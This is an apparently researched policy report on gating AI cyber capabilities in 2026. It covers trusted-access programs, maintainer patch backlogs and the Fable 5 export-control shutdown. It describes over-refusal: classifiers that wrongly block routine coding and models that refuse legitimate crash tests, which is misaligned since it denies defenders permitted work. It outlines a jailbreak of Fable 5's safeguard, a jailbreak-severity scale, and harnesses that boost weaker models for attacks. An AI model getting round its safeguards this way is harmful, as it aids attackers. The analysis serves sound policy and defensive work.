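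The second part of the defense is that users can see a block and still get an answer from another model. Visible blocks help because a user who isn't told that an answer was deliberately weakened may trust it. Anthropic's record on this is mostly good, with one exception outside cybersecurity. Willison reported in June that the company had planned to limit Fable's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users, then apologized and promised to make that safeguard visible.

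Opus 4.8, which usually takes over when Fable blocks a request, answered at least 73% of the analysis requests in CyberDualEval, so it should help many users whose code reviews were blocked by mistake. But it refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept, so a maintainer who needs a crash test will often get a second refusal. Some users get no second answer. In seconds0's test, which ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, every blocked question ended in an error message.

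Both companies point professionals to their trusted-access programs. Anthropic (2026) promises approved users only "fewer interruptions" and tells them that its usage policy still applies in full. Helton was approved in just a few days. yurukusa wrote in June that the program often rejected individual developers automatically, but gave no numbers. Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to individuals.

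Approval does not remove all refusals. Axios reported that Daybreak Blue barely changed the response rate on OpenAI's advanced test requests. But OpenAI reserves much of that work for Daybreak Red, so the test provides little evidence about whether Blue prevents mistaken blocks on the malware analysis, incident response and patch checks that OpenAI created it for. CyberDualEval does not settle this either, because it does not compare approved accounts with ordinary ones.

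## What does gating mean for open-source projects and independent researchers?

Much of the software at risk is open source, meaning anyone may read, reuse and change it. Volunteers often maintain it in their spare time. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites a study of widely used open-source projects by the Linux Foundation and Harvard. In 94% of those projects, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of a year's new code.

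A security company can collect the certificates, business registration and managed laptops required for the laboratories' more permissive access. Three volunteers who maintain a library used in thousands of commercial products probably have none of these. They can apply as individuals, but only for defensive help. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) accepts that gating gives some defenders a useful head start. The objection is that the head start goes to companies that can pay for compliance, while the maintainers they depend on must deal with whatever other people's automated tools find.

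Independent researchers face a stricter limit. Someone who has spent ten years finding serious flaws on their own cannot apply for help writing an exploit, while a new employee of an approved testing firm may get it.

The same rule affects people who write open-source attack tools. Penetration testers use free programs such as Metasploit, a large collection of exploits and the software to run them. Anthropic puts offensive tool development in Red Team Access, which is for organizations. Rapid7, the security company that runs Metasploit, could presumably qualify, but a volunteer who maintains a smaller tool alone could not. Vetting the author also achieves little if the author then publishes the tool for anyone to download. A laboratory therefore has a reason to be stricter with open-source toolmakers than with firms that keep their tools private, although small security teams depend most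 on free tools. The older restrictions were more lenient, since US export rules don't cover published software and GitHub explicitly allows dual-use research.

### The power to choose winners

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described a related worry about the security industry, where companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure but now also need access to models that a few laboratories control. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The laboratories also earn money from the customers they approve. Anthropic has since published its criteria, which should leave less room for lobbying in the lower tiers, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which security vendors may build products on their less restricted models.

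Searches for flaws in curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, give some evidence on whether access decides who finds them. On August 24, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, posted that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, could find any more flaws in it. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company Aisle found six within days.

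Fort was writing for Aisle, which sells the tool that found them, and Aisle's Jaya Baloo argues against gating. But Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, confirmed that Aisle's engineers had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person. Stenberg credited both the AI tools and the skilled people behind them. Curl may not be typical, because it is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Anthropic also later reported a high-severity flaw in it. Still, special access to a laboratory's best model was not enough to find everything that a specialist could.

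### Giving out results instead of the model

One answer to unequal access is to give people the model's findings without letting them control the model, as Claude Security does. In August, Anthropic said it was extending this design to other companies' security products. For example, a repair tool built on Mythos might return only suggested patches. Security vendors in OpenAI's partner program also build GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards into their products, but only the vendors can access the model directly.

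This arrangement suits volunteers because the developer mainly has to make sure they control the code, and has less need to check their credentials and laptops. Independent researchers gain less from it because they usually examine other people's software and often need to ask the model more questions to follow up a hunch.

The main programs for open-source projects differ in how much checking they leave to maintainers:

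| Program | What it provides | Who can take part | Who checks the findings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure program | Reports on flaws in projects that Anthropic has scanned | Anthropic chooses the projects | Outside security firms, except for reports that Anthropic sends directly |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Free periodic scans by its strongest models | Established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security | Nobody |
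| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits for using Claude | Organizations that help secure open-source software | Left to the organizations |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | Researchers' time, ChatGPT Pro, API credits, conditional access to Codex Security | More than 30 projects at launch, including curl, Go and Python | Security researchers whom OpenAI funds |

Anthropic started OSS Scanner on October 8 because it could not check its findings fast enough. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that join receive the model's reports without waiting for human review.

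The scanner also gives maintainers inputs that reproduce the flaws, and often suggests patches. CyberDualEval found that public models usually refuse to make such inputs, so without the scanner, maintainers may have to apply to get them. Core maintainers enroll their own projects, which helps keep the reports away from strangers.

But OSS Scanner will not suit the projects furthest behind, because Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Brand-new projects and most forks (separately developed copies of existing software) do not usually qualify. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026), from a German AI news site, objected that Anthropic was solving its own shortage of reviewers by passing the work to maintainers.

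The Defender Advantage Fund supports three kinds of work: patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and repair in ways that others can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants of credits, which pay for Claude but not for a volunteer's time. It had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations. TNW (2026) noted that the fund came three weeks before new European duties to report vulnerabilities took effect, when some maintainers would need the help.

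Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, pays for researchers to help open-source maintainers. The researchers first ask maintainers what they want, then confirm the flaws, remove duplicates and check the patches before sending anything. In the first five-day sprint, they found hundreds of issues to review and got dozens of patches merged. OpenAI did not say how many of the issues proved to be vulnerabilities.

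### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

A head start over attackers is useful only if someone fixes the software in time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), updated in May, gave early results from a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

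Anthropic expected more patches soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The table compares the totals for all severities in May, including those that Coopersmith (2026) copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with those that Anthropic (2026) gave in November:

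| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. But reports arrived so much faster than patches that the number of flaws without a known patch nearly tripled.

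VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, drew a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. It counted 217 flaws marked "fixed" and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity noted that the ledger had gained 4,613 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

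The figures of 217 and 629 come from different ways of counting. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the larger figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. By that count, patches rose from 421 in September to 629 in November. Fixes were arriving much faster than the ledger's 15 suggests, but far too slowly to clear the backlog.

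Some of the backlog may not need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they counted real bugs as valid even if a maintainer would consider them harmless. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

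These totals also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed privately. They therefore show Glasswing's progress on open-source projects, but not its progress overall.

### Is access or repair capacity the tighter limit?

Maintainers mostly describe a shortage of time. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main concern in a Linux Foundation survey, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

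Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that access to capable models is no longer scarce. In Valsorda's view, maintainers and attackers can both run models that match almost any security researcher, and the hard part is working out which possible flaws are real. Valsorda wrote this in June, when the public could not use Mythos, so the claim about access was somewhat too strong for the most difficult flaws.

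At curl, each AI vulnerability report takes hours to days to assess, while a confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix, Stenberg wrote in slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Better reports take longer because they are harder to dismiss. Maintainers can't simply refuse to read them, either. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports are typically accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw because an AI model found it would leave users vulnerable.

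curl joined OSS Scanner after Anthropic found the high-severity flaw. On November 5, the project received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). In Anthropic's analysis, one was medium severity and 44 were low. The email also included 23 ordinary bugs. By November 14, curl's maintainers had confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's weekly email (2026). Stenberg added that finding time to develop curl alongside the reports was a challenge.

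A less restricted model might save these maintainers some work, but the curl reports suggest the savings would be limited. Those reports already included inputs that reproduced the problems. The maintainers still had to decide whether each bug endangered anyone, which depends on how people use the software and what its developers promise them. Stenberg's slides describe AI as great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". A smaller project that receives a vague report without a test input would probably gain more from access, because it first has to find out whether the bug exists.

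AI models can also write patches, but someone still has to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex flaws, using vetted access from both laboratories, which relaxes the models' safeguards. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without breaking something else. They sometimes added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. Newer models may do better, but relaxed safeguards did not make the patches reliable in this test.

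Organizations with paid engineers provide the clearest evidence that staff matter more than access. In three weeks, companies used Anthropic's Claude Security product with Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. The volunteers and other maintainers who received Anthropic's reports had patched 629 by November, even though the more capable Mythos had found many of those flaws. The flaws may have differed in difficulty, but Anthropic attributed much of the gap in speed to companies fixing their own code. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla employs its developers and fixed 271 flaws in one release while testing Mythos Preview.

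Time to judge and repair flaws seems to be the tighter limit for most volunteer projects, so programs that check findings before reporting them should help more than programs that send everything. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. KIberblick, which runs its own small scanning service, checks each finding and includes evidence that maintainers can reproduce. It says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. That rate comes from only 15 projects, and KIberblick has an interest in the result, but it is far above the 12% for Anthropic's program.

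Checking findings also delays reports to maintainers. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. While a finding waits for review, someone else, possibly an attacker, may discover the same flaw. Funding more reviewers would shorten the delay without sending maintainers more false alarms, which is an argument for the Patch the Planet approach over credits alone.

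When a client or bounty program wants a working exploit, independent researchers are limited mainly by access. But some demand for their work is disappearing. Stenberg's project ended its bug bounty on February 1 after a flood of false AI-generated reports, and since October 20 it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public. Valsorda doubts that outside researchers can help much with triage unless maintainers already trust them. Defense Access lets individuals confirm flaws before reporting them, which could help them earn that trust.

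## What part do governments play in deciding access?

The US government influences access mainly through voluntary arrangements in which developers let it test new models early and consult it about who gets them first. In June 2026 it went further and barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone until the government relented.

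### The Fable 5 shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past a safeguard on Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all laboratories' frontier models, not only Anthropic's, were a concern. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

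A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model in the United States or abroad. Both models were unavailable to all users by about 10 p.m.

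Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The Commerce Department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

On June 26, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

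### The government's reasons

The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so its position is known mostly from what officials told reporters. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account on the record. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Politico interview in which a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

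Some of the distrust began before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on The Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations due to get Mythos, many of them overseas. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when the government asked. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. This may explain why the government responded with an order about nationality to a jailbreak that people of any nationality could have used.

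People close to Anthropic dispute the account of the phone calls. They told Fox Business that the first call included no details of the problem and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Almost all the testimony about the calls is anonymous and comes from people with a stake in the dispute, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

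### Could weaker models do the same?

The technical disagreement is easier to judge. The Amazon technique got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and demonstrate an exploit for one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. All eight models that tried to demonstrate the exploit succeeded, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

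An attacker would therefore have gained very little from what the researchers extracted. The comparison does not show what the same technique would have done on harder targets, where Fable 5 is much stronger than Haiku. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models. Its announcement also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's account of their opinion and does not come from CAISI itself. If it is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of the safeguards whose failure another part had used to justify the order.

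Katie Moussouris, who had worked on the Wassenaar talks, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had supplied. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because Amazon's researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She and dozens of other security experts then signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories found Mythos-class models good at exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order left out OpenAI's comparable Daybreak.

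An administration official responded to the last point by telling Axios that other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic and its defenders looked at what this jailbreak had released, while the government seems to have been thinking about everything the model could do if its safeguards failed. A small jailbreak is only weak evidence that a larger one exists, since researchers find small ones in every model. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so a government that insisted on them would have to keep every capable model off the market.

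Anthropic got Fable 5 back partly by retraining its classifier, which then wrongly blocked more routine coding and debugging. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do this work all day, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Moussouris also expected other US developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid export controls of their own. Anthropic later decided to let everyone search source code for flaws, which covers much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do.

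### Nationality as a condition of access

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and to any organization incorporated abroad. It therefore covered a British hospital and an Anthropic engineer on a work visa just as it covered a Russian intelligence officer. Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so the order mainly added restrictions on people in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States.

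Nationality is also hard to check. Most of Fable 5's users had never shown Anthropic any identification. Even Anthropic's vetting program for security work accepts a driver's license, which usually doesn't show citizenship. A developer that had to enforce such an order would need passports or residence papers from everyone, including people who only wanted help with a website. The order would still give American criminals access. Rozenshtein points out that it could also shut out some of the researchers a developer needs to repair its safeguards.

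Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to impose the restriction. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. It is unsettled whether someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has received any technology. Mayer Brown notes that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

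Harvard Law Review compares AI models with ordinary software. Under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled form of a program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The rules tolerate this risk, which is similar to one the government could raise about AI models, namely that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation).

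Rozenshtein found the legal basis more plausible. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so a model's answer about such a tool might qualify as technology. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but it is a weaker basis for barring foreigners from the whole model unless the developer's filters do not work. The department's letter also cited a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

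Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later but has not given up the power it claimed. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI security tools online could face the same controls.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, neither side could point to an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

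| Axis | What it measures | What makes the score high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The answers would speed up even an expert |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | The same technique works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It works on the first or second try |
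| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling AI models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level exploits but takes weeks of careful prompting could therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. For example, a jailbreak that rarely works might be given a higher level if it has already produced a new, critical flaw in widely used software.

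A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, the lowest level, regardless of the other three axes. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero.

By Anthropic's comparison, the Amazon technique would probably score zero or close to it. Anthropic designed the scale and ran the comparison, and the result would have supported its position in June. Other assessors could repeat such a test if they had the prompts and the models, which is an advantage over arguing about whether something is a cyber weapon. But the scale only rates jailbreaks people have already found, so it doesn't address the government's worry about what a Mythos-level model might do after the next jailbreak is found. The draft also sets no level at which a government should step in.

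### The executive order and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary process for new models:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
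2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

A May draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help with the repair backlog if it has enough staff.

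The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The capability thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also secret, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the developer limits its employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it.

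In September, a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed unanswered questions about it in *The Many Open Questions*. A security firm can look up what Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, but it cannot find out how to qualify as one of the government's trusted partners.

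### GPT-5.6 and "voluntary" limits

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6, the model family that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, to everyone on June 26. The U.S. government asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026) reports that officials considered the model's abilities similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

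The delay lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI called it a short-term step. But the request reached OpenAI while Fable 5 was still offline, and the company could see what might happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. The think tank, which opposes the administration, accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and court review, because a president could otherwise favor some companies and punish others.

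Senator Mark Warner questioned whether hostility to Anthropic was behind the export controls. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 is some evidence that officials were also worried about the capability itself, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

Other arrangements are less controversial. CAISI has run voluntary pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for joint research, and quick warning of significant jailbreaks. In October, Anthropic and the government also began jointly reviewing each application for Specialized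 Access, the company's highest tier, which gives officials a say over individual customers as well as models.

### Allied governments and foreign companies

Organizations outside the United States have had to wait for the US government to approve their access. When the government partly relaxed the order on June 26, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to some US organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Its foreign Glasswing partners still had no access while the company discussed expanding it with officials. Many of these partners run power, water and health systems that attackers could target in the meantime.

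It is unclear what the August framework offers foreign governments. Axios could not establish whether any would qualify as a trusted partner, and in October Conner still listed sharing models with them as an open question. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested an early version of Claude Opus 5. Testing a model shows a government what attackers may soon be able to do, but does not by itself let the country's hospitals and banks use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

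### Does any law require vetting?

In the United States, the executive order relies on cooperation, and Just Security points out that a mandatory licensing scheme would need authority from an existing or new law. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Warner wants Congress to set rules for testing and approving frontier models. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Developers can face penalties under export law for giving controlled technology to the wrong person, but the law does not specify how they should vet security researchers.

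The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to vet users. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, so a program like Daybreak could help a developer show that it complies.

Britain has no general AI statute, but its Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Although the act does not require identity checks, a developer that had examined its customers and their work could more easily show that it had no such belief.

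## How far does gating keep these capabilities from attackers?

Gating keeps the strongest models' attack capabilities away from most attackers for some months, until similar models without safeguards appear. It does much less against the AI-assisted attacks that security agencies described in late 2026, which used freely available tools and familiar weaknesses.

### Open-weight substitutes

An attacker who can't get exploits from a gated model can download an open-weight one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

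On 70 short security tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

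AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. It made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

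AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The first evidence on this question came later in July from Kimi K3, a model from Beijing-based Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) assessed it jointly with AISI, and Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed.

Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it turned none of them into an exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the leading US models did so for 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best US models did so six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards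 did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

So attackers already had a partial substitute for gated models when attacking small, weakly defended networks, but not when developing full exploits for well-protected software such as a browser. Gating also withholds little when the flaw is known and fairly simple. In the November CyberDualEval test, open-weight models completed roughly 60% of the risky requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check. Even small models had reproduced the exploit behind the Fable 5 shutdown.

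### Have rivals caught up with Mythos?

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark came only in December, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast.

About a month before Anthropic made its forecast, a closed rival, GPT-5.5, became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to AISI. By late July, CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones, one of those simulations. But their developers can screen requests and ban users, so these models did not by themselves give attackers an unrestricted substitute.

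Models without such controls took longer to reach these capabilities. If open-weight models had trailed Mythos Preview by AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months, an equivalent would have appeared between August and November. In July, Kimi K3 fell well short of Mythos Preview.

In a ranking of nine American and nine Chinese models that the consulting firm Booz Allen published in September, only Claude Mythos completed an intrusion by itself. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, the firm gave each model an attacking computer but no ready-made tools. It then checked network logs to see how far the model had really got. With a stolen employee login, Mythos took control of the network on every attempt. It also succeeded without a login, which no other model did. (Booz Allen has since tested newer models and revised the ranking.)

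### Tools that make weaker models stronger

Booz Allen then gave the 15th-place model a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and manages its work. With the harness, that model matched Mythos. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concluded that tests of models alone materially understate the risk. This is a serious problem for gating because a laboratory controls access to its own model but not to the harnesses other people build.

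Attackers have been using one such harness, Artex, since at least August, when a Chinese security engineer posted it on GitHub as an open-source penetration-testing tool. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that it can turn any language model into a powerful hacking tool and that both criminals and governments have used it. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

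The FBI's notice, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), links Artex to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Attackers used Artex to compromise a cloud backup service, then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of the service's customers. In December, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials had tied the tool to breaches at both agencies.

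The developer removed Artex from GitHub in October, but modified copies, archives and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributes the rise largely to the wide availability of such harnesses, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Resold access to an ordinary account would normally still carry the public safeguards, so the reselling is not evidence that gated capabilities have leaked.

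The attackers used no new weaknesses. The harnesses let them work quickly, persistently and at low cost, and the NCSC thinks standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw. Gating exploit development can do little to stop an intruder who gets in with a forgotten credential.

### Leaks, stolen accounts and misuse

The clearest public account of a leak came in April, when Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unapproved outside group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release. The group got in partly because one member worked for Anthropic as a third-party contractor. It reportedly had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems.

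If Bloomberg's account is right, stricter vetting of customers would not have kept the group out, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's suppliers. Mythos Preview had only about 50 approved partners at the time, but a short customer list does not secure a model that contractors can also reach.

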